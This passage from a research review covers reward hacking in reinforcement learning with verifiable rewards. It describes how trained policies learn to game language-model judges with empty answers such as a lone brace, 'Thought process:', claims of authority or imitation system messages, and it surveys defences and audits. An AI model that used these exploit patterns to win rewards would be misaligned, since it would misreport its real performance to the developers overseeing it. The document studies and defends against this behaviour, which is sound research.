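The time until exploitation was close to inversely proportional to exposure. A line fitted to the 12 runs gives approximately

$$\text{step} \approx \frac{281}{\text{exposure}^{1.03}}$$

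so the brace in the example would take over at about step 58, and "Thought process:", if it were alone, at about step 119. This is what one would expect if a pattern needs a roughly fixed number of rewards. The number was only roughly fixed, since the exploited patterns had collected between 234 and 804 rewards beforehand.

The formula does not explain why nothing happened below an exposure of 1.92. It predicts step 281 for a pattern with an exposure of 1, which is just inside the limit. Weakly rewarded patterns may fade before they collect enough rewards, because the planted answers became rarer during training unless the judge accepted them.

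### Tests with two planted patterns

Planting all 14 patterns meant replacing about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, far more than a developer would let through by accident. Lyu and colleagues therefore did six more runs, each with only two patterns planted, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose pairs in which one pattern had the higher propensity and the other had the higher FPR. The table gives the values for the two runs with each pair.

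| Judge | Planted pattern | Propensity | FPR | Exposure | Exploited from step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claim of authority | 2.1%, 2.2% | 61% | 3.3, 3.4 | 60, 50 |
| | Claim phrased as an explanation | 0.6%, 0.4% | 90% | 1.4, 0.9 | never, 70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Opening brace | 2.5%, 2.6% | 69% | 4.3, 4.6 | 40, 40 |
| | "Thought process:" | 0.7%, 0.6% | 86% | 1.5, 1.2 | 50, 170 |
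| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claim phrased as an explanation | 1.4%, 1.6% | 90% | 3.2, 3.7 | 60, 50 |
| | Imitation system message | 1.9%, 2.0% | 30% | 1.4, 1.6 | never, never |

In all six runs, the policy exploited the pattern with the higher exposure first. Predictions based on FPR alone would have been wrong for the first four runs, and those based on propensity alone for the last two.

The researchers excluded close contests. Before training, they required the leading pattern to have at least 1.3 times the exposure of the next, and they dropped one planned pair because they could not reliably order it from the measurements. The predictions were less exact about timing than about order. All six events fell inside the predicted windows, but the windows were wide (steps 44 to 153 in one case), and every event came earlier than the central prediction.

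In another four runs, a rule rejected one pattern to simulate a developer's patch. Exposure correctly predicted the first exploited pattern in three of these runs, while FPR alone predicted it in none. In two runs, the rule blocked the pattern that the policy had exploited first in the original run. The policy then exploited a different pattern, only 10 steps later than before in one run and 20 in the other.

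### Why only hard prompts led to exploitation

All the exploitation in the main runs happened on hard problems, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. On easy problems, which it had solved five to seven times, even patterns with exposures as high as 9.4 did not spread. In each of twelve pairs of runs, the two runs differed only in problem difficulty. The policy exploited the judge only in the hard-problem run in seven of these pairs, and there was no pair in which it did so only in the easy-problem run.

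Early in training, the judges accepted 14.7% of the planted answers on both hard and easy problems. The difference between the two sets comes from GRPO, which gives an accepted response a larger advantage when fewer others in its group pass. In a group of eight, using the sample standard deviation, an empty answer gets an advantage of +2.47 if it is the only accepted response and +0.54 if it is one of six. In the first ten steps, the more easily fooled judges accepted about a fifth of all responses to hard problems and nearly two thirds of those to easy ones. On average, an accepted exploit therefore got about 2.6 times as large an advantage on hard problems as on easy ones.

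A pattern also loses ground each time the judge rejects it. Counting both outcomes, if the judge accepts a share q of the group, the pattern's average advantage is proportional to

$$\frac{\text{FPR} - q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}$$

A pattern that the judge accepts 60% of the time scores +1.0 on this measure when q is 20%, but about −0.1 when q is 65%. On the easy problems, honest attempts passed more often than such a pattern did, so training discouraged it regardless of how many rewards it collected. A pattern accepted 90% of the time would still gain on easy problems, though more slowly than on hard ones, so longer training might have led to exploitation on those problems too.

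The two sets differed in difficulty and also in the proportion of problems from each of the two source datasets. The gap in acceptance rates remained when the researchers looked only at problems from one source, but they did not train on single-source sets.

The same formula helps explain the one wrong prediction in the runs with a blocked pattern. Exposure was highest for the imitation system message, which the judge accepted 30% of the time. But the judge already accepted 26% of the starting policy's responses, so the message had almost no average advantage and did not spread. Weighting average advantage by propensity gives a more complete score than exposure. This score also ranked the wrong pattern first in this run, but it ranked the winning pattern second, while exposure ranked it third.

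### Later takeovers

Exposure describes the starting policy, so it can predict which pattern the policy exploits first but not which it exploits later. In six runs, the policy later began to exploit a second pattern, and in all six the judge accepted the second pattern more often than the first.

In the runs with Qwen2.5-7B as the judge, the policy exploited the opening brace first because it wrote the brace about four times as often as "Thought process:". As the brace spread, the judge's acceptance rate for the whole group rose from about 21% towards 69%, the rate at which it accepted the brace. When every response in a group is a brace, their average advantage is zero. "Thought process:" had an FPR of 86%, so its average advantage was still positive, and by step 300 it had replaced the brace in both runs.

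A takeover also requires the policy to keep writing the second pattern. In one run, the two patterns were a claim of authority and a claim phrased as an explanation. The judge accepted the explanation more often, but the policy had stopped writing it by the time that pattern could have gained, so the claim of authority kept its lead.

### Why the more accurate checker was exploited

Exposure may explain why the policy in Huang and colleagues' training runs exploited their fine-tuned checker but not the less accurate model it was fine-tuned from. They guessed that the policy was not strong enough to exploit the original model's flaws.

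Lyu and colleagues trained the same three starting policies against each checker. The fine-tuned checker accepted a lone opening brace on 63% of problems and "Thought process:" on 61%, compared with 13% and 37% for the original model. If 2% of a policy's responses are a lone brace, the fine-tuned checker rewards that response an average of 3.2 times per step, and the original 0.7 times.

On hard problems, all three policies exploited the fine-tuned checker, although it was more accurate than the original model on ordinary answers (97.9% against 93.3%). Only one policy exploited the original model, and that was the only case in which a pattern's exposure to the original model exceeded 1.92. The starting policies were the same, so a difference in their strength can't explain why more of them exploited the fine-tuned checker.

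This is good evidence for the explanation, but it does not settle what happened in Huang and colleagues' own runs, because nobody measured how often their 7-billion-parameter policy wrote a brace before training. That policy also learned to write gibberish, which the original checker had accepted about twice as often as the fine-tuned one in their static test. FPR therefore wrongly predicts that the original checker would be more vulnerable to gibberish, unless the policy found particular strings that the fine-tuned checker accepted unusually often.

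### Policies without planted patterns

The main limit on these results is that Lyu and colleagues had to plant the patterns. None of the three control runs led to exploitation within 300 steps. The original policy wrote pattern answers in about one in 9,200 responses, so a sample of 4,000 would usually contain none. Measuring exposure from such a sample can rank patterns the policy already writes fairly often, but it can miss one that is rare at first and becomes more common later.

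Real policies find flaws that nobody planted, as in the runs that ended in braces and opening phrases. Gupta and Joshi cite a study with ten random seeds in which five runs collapsed. Exposure measured before training would have been the same for every seed, so it could not have predicted which runs would collapse.

Fine-tuning can unintentionally make a model more likely to cheat. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle that they could either solve or pass by rewriting the program that tested their solution. Of eight models trained directly with reinforcement learning, two learned to cheat. The researchers then fine-tuned the other six on all the solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini that passed the tests, about 1.2% of which had passed by cheating. In later reinforcement learning, two of the six models cheated in 80% to 90% of their responses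 at their peak.

Khalifa and colleagues also varied the share of cheating examples in a fine-tuning set of fixed size. Three small models began to cheat earlier when the share was 10% or 20% than when it was 5%, as expected if exposure matters. Lyu and colleagues' own runs provide weaker evidence on dose. Policies exploited none of the patterns planted at 0.3%, 2 of 112 at 1.2% and 7 of 112 at 4.0%, but the trend was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.056).

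Exposure also doesn't account for whether a pattern tends to accompany good work, which Egashira and colleagues' conditional advantage measures. This matters little for a lone brace, which is never correct, but it matters more when the policy can add a rewarded feature to a genuine response. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-4B a bonus for one feature of this kind per run, such as certain words or praise for its own answer, without planting the feature in the policy. The policy exploited six of the eight bonuses, starting between steps 68 and 478.

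The policy generally exploited features sooner when they accompanied good responses early in training. On an instruction-following dataset, the odds that a response contained the rewarded words were about the same for good and bad responses, and the policy began exploiting those words at step 116. The odds of self-praise were about half as high for good responses as for bad ones, and the policy began exploiting it at step 478. With only six cases, other differences between the features could explain part of this pattern. The researchers suspect that the policy never exploited the other two bonuses because it rarely produced the features they rewarded, which would be consistent with an effect of exposure.

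It is also unclear whether the 1.92 level applies to other training set-ups. N is the same for every pattern within a run, so it affects the size of each exposure but not the order of the patterns. Huang and colleagues used 8,192 responses per step, 32 times as many as Lyu and colleagues, which makes every exposure 32 times as large. But an update averages over all the responses in a batch, so each reward in a larger batch probably counts for less.

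Lyu and colleagues tested one small policy on problems with whole-number answers, and a larger policy might produce patterns outside their list of 14. They also stopped training at 300 steps. Extending their timing formula to an exposure of 0.03 gives more than 10,000 steps, about as long as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training. This extrapolation goes far beyond the range they measured, and nobody has tested whether such a rare pattern would eventually spread or disappear.

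## Ways to reduce false positives and how far each has been tested

Researchers have proposed many ways to stop checkers from rewarding wrong answers, but have usually tested each against a single kind of error. Gupta and Joshi survey 58 studies. Only seven of these tested a defence during training against false positives that a policy can learn to cause, and each of the seven used one task or a few models.

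### Retraining the judge

A developer can train a judge to reject empty answers by showing it examples of them. Zhao and colleagues started with the 160,000 labelled examples used to train Multi-sub RM, a checker that already accepted few such answers. They picked 20,000 of the examples at random, had GPT-4o-mini write a step-by-step solution to each question, kept only the first sentence and labelled it NO. One of these sentences only restates the task, which is to find two sets and then their intersection. The researchers checked that none of their ten test responses appeared among the additions, then fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on all 180,000 examples.

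| Checker | Average FPR on empty answers | Highest FPR for one response on one dataset | Accuracy on VerifyBench | Accuracy on VerifyBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-sub RM (7B, no additions) | 1.1% | 11.5% | 95.0% | 82.5% |
| Retrained 7B model | 0.1% | 2.9% | 94.5% | 84.4% |
| Retrained 32B model | 0.8% | 5.4% | 95.2% | 86.8% |

The retrained judges were not noticeably worse at judging genuine attempts. The added examples lowered the average false positive rate by only one percentage point, because the original 160,000 examples had already produced most of the reduction. The drop in the highest rate, from 11.5% to 2.9%, matters more for training.

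The method requires 20,000 short generations and one fine-tuning run, and judging a rollout takes the same compute as before. Its coverage is less certain, because the added training examples were all solution openings and the ten test responses were openings, punctuation or blanks. Zhao and colleagues did not test bare claims that the answer is correct, and they leave phrases from the end of a solution, such as remarks about having checked it, to future work. They also found that phrases close in meaning to known ones can fool a judge. GPT-4o accepted "mental process" on 16.1% of GSM8K problems.

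They conclude that the retrained judges are safe to use in RLVR, but they tested the judges only on fixed responses and did not train a policy against them. Gupta and Joshi describe another study in which retraining the judge prevented collapses during training, although the retrained judge still wrongly accepted strings found by a new search.

### Shorter prompts and format checks

Leaving the question out of the judge's prompt requires no extra resources and sharply lowered the average acceptance rate for empty answers in mathematics, but the worst cases improved less. On MATH, Qwen2.5-7B's highest acceptance rate for any of the ten responses fell from 31.0% with the question to 22.2% without it.

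Zhao and colleagues tested this only on fixed data. In Lyu and colleagues' training runs, policies learned to output just a single brace, which the same 7B model accepted, although the model was never given the question.

A format check is a small program that rejects certain responses before they reach the judge. It might require at least one digit when the reference answer is a number, which would block responses consisting only of a brace, a colon or "Thought process:". This check takes almost no computing time, but it also rejects correct answers that the policy writes in words.

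Froger and colleagues include what they call anti-hacking checks in Gaia2, where a language model judges flexible text such as the body of an email. They report precision only for the whole checker, on fixed attempts, so their results do not show how much these checks contribute.

Blocking one pattern helps only briefly, since policies in Lyu and colleagues' runs soon exploited another. A check works better if it tests a property that every valid answer must have. Helff and colleagues did this in their logic puzzles by renaming the trains, but few tasks allow such a test.

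### Using a trusted checker on some steps

Sometimes a reliable checker exists but takes too many resources to run on every rollout. Egashira and colleagues tested whether using it occasionally would be enough. In their arithmetic experiments, they alternated between an exact checker and one with a planted flaw.

Using the exact checker once every ten steps was enough to make training only delayed in the cases where the flaw had stalled it. When the flaw had made training collapse, the same schedule only slowed the collapse slightly, and preventing it required the exact checker on every second step. A 500-step run with 256 rollouts per step produces 128,000 rollouts, of which the exact checker has to judge 12,800 on the first schedule and 64,000 on the second.

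The policies kept using the trigger but learned to combine it with correct arithmetic. In most cases, the flawed checker's FPR still rose to 1. Once that checker accepts everything, the policy learns only from the exact steps, which explains why it improves slowly but in the right direction.

Collapsed policies are probably harder to rescue because an exact step has so few correct answers to reinforce. The Qwen policy that collapsed on "python" ended with 0.6% of its answers correct. A group of four answers would then have about a 2.4% chance of including a correct one, so only one or two of the 64 prompts in a step would provide a signal. For a stalled policy that gets 64% right, about 52 prompts would, if all the problems were equally hard. A developer who plans to alternate should therefore begin before accuracy falls.

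These runs tested the remedy during training and against exploitable errors, which few others have done. But they used only one arithmetic task, and their trusted checker was perfect. In most other subjects, the trusted checker would be a person or a larger model, which would also make errors.

### Correcting the gradient

Gradient corrections change how training uses the checker's verdicts without changing the checker. Cai and colleagues derived two, both for a checker that makes random errors at fixed rates.

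The backward correction replaces each reward r with

$$\hat r = \frac{r - \text{FPR}}{1 - \text{FPR} - \text{FNR}}$$

With an FPR of 10% and an FNR of 20%, an accepted response gets +1.29 and a rejected one gets −0.14. A correct response passes 80% of the time, so it averages 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14, or 1. A wrong response averages 0, so both averages match the rewards a perfect checker would give.

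This correction needs both error rates, and it becomes unstable when the checker is inaccurate. If both rates are 40%, the two corrected rewards are +3 and −2, so every mistaken verdict has a much larger effect. In Cai and colleagues' tests, overestimating the rates hurt performance for the same reason.

The forward correction needs only the FNR. It multiplies each response's gradient by FNR if the checker accepted the response and by FNR − 1 if it did not. With the same rates as before, these weights are +0.2 and −0.8. The average weight is then 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0 for a correct response and 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7 for a wrong one. Training therefore makes wrong responses less likely, which makes correct ones more likely because the probabilities add up to 1.

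Neither correction works if the corrected rewards are fed into GRPO as usual. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the standard deviation, which undoes any fixed rescaling of a yes-or-no reward. Cai and colleagues therefore pass them directly to the update.

One method estimates the false negative rate (FNR) during training by having TinyV, a small model, recheck a random sample of the responses that the rules rejected. Suppose the rules accept 400 of 1,000 responses and TinyV overturns 6 of 60 sampled rejections. That implies about 60 wrongly rejected responses among the 600, and an FNR of 60 / (400 + 60), or 13%. The method assumes that every response the rules accepted was correct. TinyV's own false positives also push the estimate up.

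The table gives average scores on six mathematics benchmarks with real checkers.

| Policy | Before training | Rules | Language-model judge | Rules, with TinyV rechecking rejections | The same, with forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6 | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
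| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

Forward correction scored 1.4 to 2.4 points higher than rules alone, but required running a 1.5-billion-parameter model on some of the rejected responses. The gains come from handling false negatives better, not from removing false positives. Some of the improvement may also come from bypassing GRPO's usual scaling. Egashira and colleagues describe the correction as effectively a change in learning rate. Rechecking rejections without the correction did worse than rules alone for three of the four policies, whereas the earlier work on TinyV had found a benefit.

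Cai and colleagues also tested errors that were not purely random, fixing the FPR at 20% and setting the FNR to 5% or 45% depending on the answer's format. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score fell from 20.3 to 17.6 without a correction, but rose to 31.2 with the backward correction and 31.9 with the forward one. However, only the false negatives depended on the format, so the false positives followed no pattern that the policy could learn to exploit.

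Neither method works against an exploitable false positive, because both give every accepted response the same value. Suppose the policy starts to output a lone brace, which the checker always accepts. With the rates above, the backward correction gives the brace +1.29 every time, while a correct response gets 1 on average. The forward correction gives the brace +0.2 and a correct response 0 on average, so training favours the brace under both methods.

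According to Gupta and Joshi, nobody has tested either correction against a flaw of this kind. They also cite a study in which the forward correction failed even when it used the true error rates, because the wrong reference answers followed the model's own mistakes.

### Auditing accepted responses

Training needs information that the checker does not provide to distinguish correct answers from wrong answers that the checker accepts. *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, published in September 2026, proves this by comparing two worlds with the same checker, one where every accepted response is correct and another where some are wrong. The checker gives the same rewards in both, so the rollouts, gradients and reward curves follow the same distribution. A monitor that uses only this record would therefore raise an alarm equally often in both worlds.

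The proof covers the worst case, including the possibility that a lone brace is the right answer. In practice, a person reading the rollouts would notice the braces, but only because they already know something about what a correct answer looks like.

The paper's remedy gets this knowledge from audits, in which a trusted source labels some of the accepted responses as correct or wrong. Let g be the ordinary gradient, which points in the direction that raises the checker's reward fastest. Let h be the gradient of the probability of the accepted errors that the audits found. Moving the policy against h would make those errors rarer, but it could make correct responses rarer too, because both depend on the same parameters. The method therefore removes the part of h that lies along g and updates the policy in the direction

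$$g - \lambda\left(h - \frac{g \cdot h}{\lVert g \rVert^2}\, g\right)$$

where λ sets the strength of the correction. The term in brackets is at right angles to g, so it does not change how fast total acceptance grows. Every accepted response is either correct or wrong, so any growth that the correction takes from the errors goes to the correct responses. Suppose ordinary training would raise acceptance by 1 percentage point, with errors contributing 0.7 and correct responses 0.3. If the correction lowers the errors' growth by 0.9, errors fall by 0.2 points and correct responses rise by 1.2.

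The paper calls this outcome selective control and proves that it occurs whenever the correction outweighs the reward's pull towards errors. It also limits q, the share of accepted responses that are wrong, after training time t:

$$q(t) \le e^{-\lambda\kappa t}\,q(0) + \frac{D}{4\lambda\kappa}\left(1 - e^{-\lambda\kappa t}\right)$$

Here D is an upper limit on the pull towards errors, and κ is a lower limit on the correction's strength relative to q. The initial share of errors fades, but a constant pull can leave a remainder of up to D/(4λκ).

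The guarantee requires a checker that never rejects a correct response, audits that cover every accepted error the policy produces, and training that follows the exact gradient in infinitely small steps. The correction must also keep some of its strength. If nearly every accepted response is wrong, g and h point in almost the same direction, and removing the shared part leaves little. Like alternation, the method should therefore work better before a collapse than after one.

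The researchers designed the language-model test to break some of these assumptions. The task was to replace each digit in a sequence according to given rules, but the checker looked only at the last two digits of the result. If the correct output were 8124, it would also accept 6024. Each prompt included a hint with a wrong beginning and the correct last two digits, so the policy could pass by copying it. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2-0.5B on a mixture of 30% correct responses, 30% wrong responses that the checker accepted and 40% wrong responses that it rejected. They then trained it with GRPO for 20 rounds, using five random seeds.

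| Training | Correct on test prompts |
|---|---|
| GRPO alone | 2.2% |
| With audits of every accepted response | 97.2% |
| With audits of a random quarter of accepted responses | 95.2% |

With GRPO alone, the checker accepted 99.4% of the responses, so the reward did not reveal the failure. The run with a quarter of the audits is more useful, because a developer who can audit every accepted response could withhold the reward from the wrong ones.

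Partial auditing probably worked so well because copying the hint is a single trick, so making one copied answer less likely makes the others less likely too. Mistakes that differ from problem to problem, such as wrong programs that pass weak unit tests, might need far more audits. The test also used a very small model and a flaw that the researchers had taught it. Nobody has yet shown the method working against an ordinary judge with unknown flaws.

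The projection may also matter. In a simpler learning problem without a language model, the paper compared it with a correction that moved directly against h. At first, the direct correction made both errors and correct responses rarer.

### Reward-model scores and checks on reasoning

Another approach combines a rule's verdict with the score of a reward model, which rates responses on a continuous scale. Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, call their version HERO. It ranks responses only against others in the group that received the same verdict from the rules. If s is a response's score rescaled to run from 0 to 1 within that set, the reward is

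$$\hat r = -\alpha + 2\alpha s \ \text{ if rejected}, \qquad \hat r = 1 - \beta + 2\beta s \ \text{ if accepted}$$

With α and β set to 0.05, HERO gives rejected responses rewards between −0.05 and 0.05, and accepted responses rewards between 0.95 and 1.05. It then gives more weight to prompts on which the reward model's scores vary widely.

This design limits the damage from a lenient reward model. The rules decide which range a response's score falls into, so the reward model can't score a wrong answer that the rules reject above a correct one that they accept. On 750 responses to problems with awkward answers, the reward model AceMath-7B-RM accepted between 18% and 46% of wrong answers, depending on the threshold, while one version of Math-Verify accepted none.

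Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 62.0 on four mathematics benchmarks after training with HERO, compared with 58.3 with rules alone and 56.4 with the reward model alone. Tao and colleagues report accuracy but no false-positive rates for these runs. Grading the rejected responses helped more than grading the accepted ones, which suggests that most of the gain came from prompts where the rules gave every rollout the same reward.

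HERO still has the rules' false positives, since a wrong answer that the rules accept gets a reward of at least 0.95. It can also create a milder kind when the rules reject every answer in a group, because the reward model's scores alone then determine which wrong answer ranks highest. GRPO's scaling can make a reward difference of 0.1 in such a group count as much as a difference of 1. HERO also requires running a 7-billion-parameter model on every rollout.

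Models that score individual reasoning steps have a similar weakness when they supply the whole reward. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a 1.5-billion-parameter policy trained this way fell from 71% to 31% accuracy on GSM8K. The problem did not occur when the step-scoring model was used only after every rollout had failed. In another study they cite, 43% of the reward a policy had gained from such a model disappeared when researchers rephrased the policy's responses, so much of the gain had come from style. Marking schemes for whole solutions reduced miracle steps in training but hardly changed the number of unsound solutions.

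### A worked audit

Whichever remedy a developer chooses, the checker needs testing on the policy's own responses. Even if it rejects all 471 wrong responses in a sample with one response per prompt, its true FPR could still be above zero. A checker with an FPR of f would reject all 471 with probability (1 − f)⁴⁷¹, which is 5% when f is about 0.6%. This value of f is the 95% upper bound on the FPR, and the common shortcut 3/n gives nearly the same result.

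If a training step has 256 rollouts and 83% of them are wrong, the checker checks about 212 wrong responses per step. An FPR of 0.64% would then produce about 1.4 false rewards per step, or nearly 700 over 500 steps. The developer would need to test the checker on about 6,400 wrong responses, with none accepted, to lower the bound to one false reward every ten steps.

The bound assumes that the responses are independent. If the developer took eight responses from each of 59 prompts, and the checker's errors within a prompt had the correlation of 0.53 that Gupta and Joshi cite for rules, the sample would give about as much information as 100 independent responses. The bound would rise to roughly 3%, or more than six false rewards per step. If all 471 probes used the same string, the result would apply only to that string, and the developer would also need to know how often the policy writes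 it to estimate how many false rewards it would cause.

An audit can also become outdated within about 50 steps, as it would have in Egashira and colleagues' runs with a 10% tolerance. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training, and reporting an oracle reward beside the training reward. More frequent checks would give a developer time to act. In the invented example below, a trusted checker labels 400 random rollouts every 100 steps, or about 1.6% of all rollouts.

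| Step | Training reward | Oracle reward | Wrong but accepted | Correct but rejected | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 2 of 332 | 8 of 68 | 0.6% |
| 100 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 5 of 260 | 14 of 140 | 1.9% |
| 200 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 60 of 264 | 12 of 136 | 22.7% |

By step 100, both rewards have risen. The training reward is still slightly below the oracle reward because false negatives outnumber false positives. The FPR appears to have tripled, but two and five acceptances are too few to establish a trend. By step 200, the training reward has risen by another 0.13, while the oracle reward has stopped rising. The gap between them is 0.12, with a standard error of about 0.02, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

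The developer should then stop the run and read the 60 accepted errors. If many of them share a phrase or format, the policy has probably found a flaw in the checker, and the developer should restart from the step 100 checkpoint once the checker rejects that pattern. If the errors have nothing in common, the checker may have become less accurate on the policy's newer responses, and blocking a pattern won't help.

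The oracle labels should stay out of the reward, or the policy will optimise against the oracle as well. Keeping them separate is not always enough, since Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which policies trained against reasoning judges also learned to fool the stronger model that served as the oracle. Having a person relabel a few dozen responses at each check would help reveal this.
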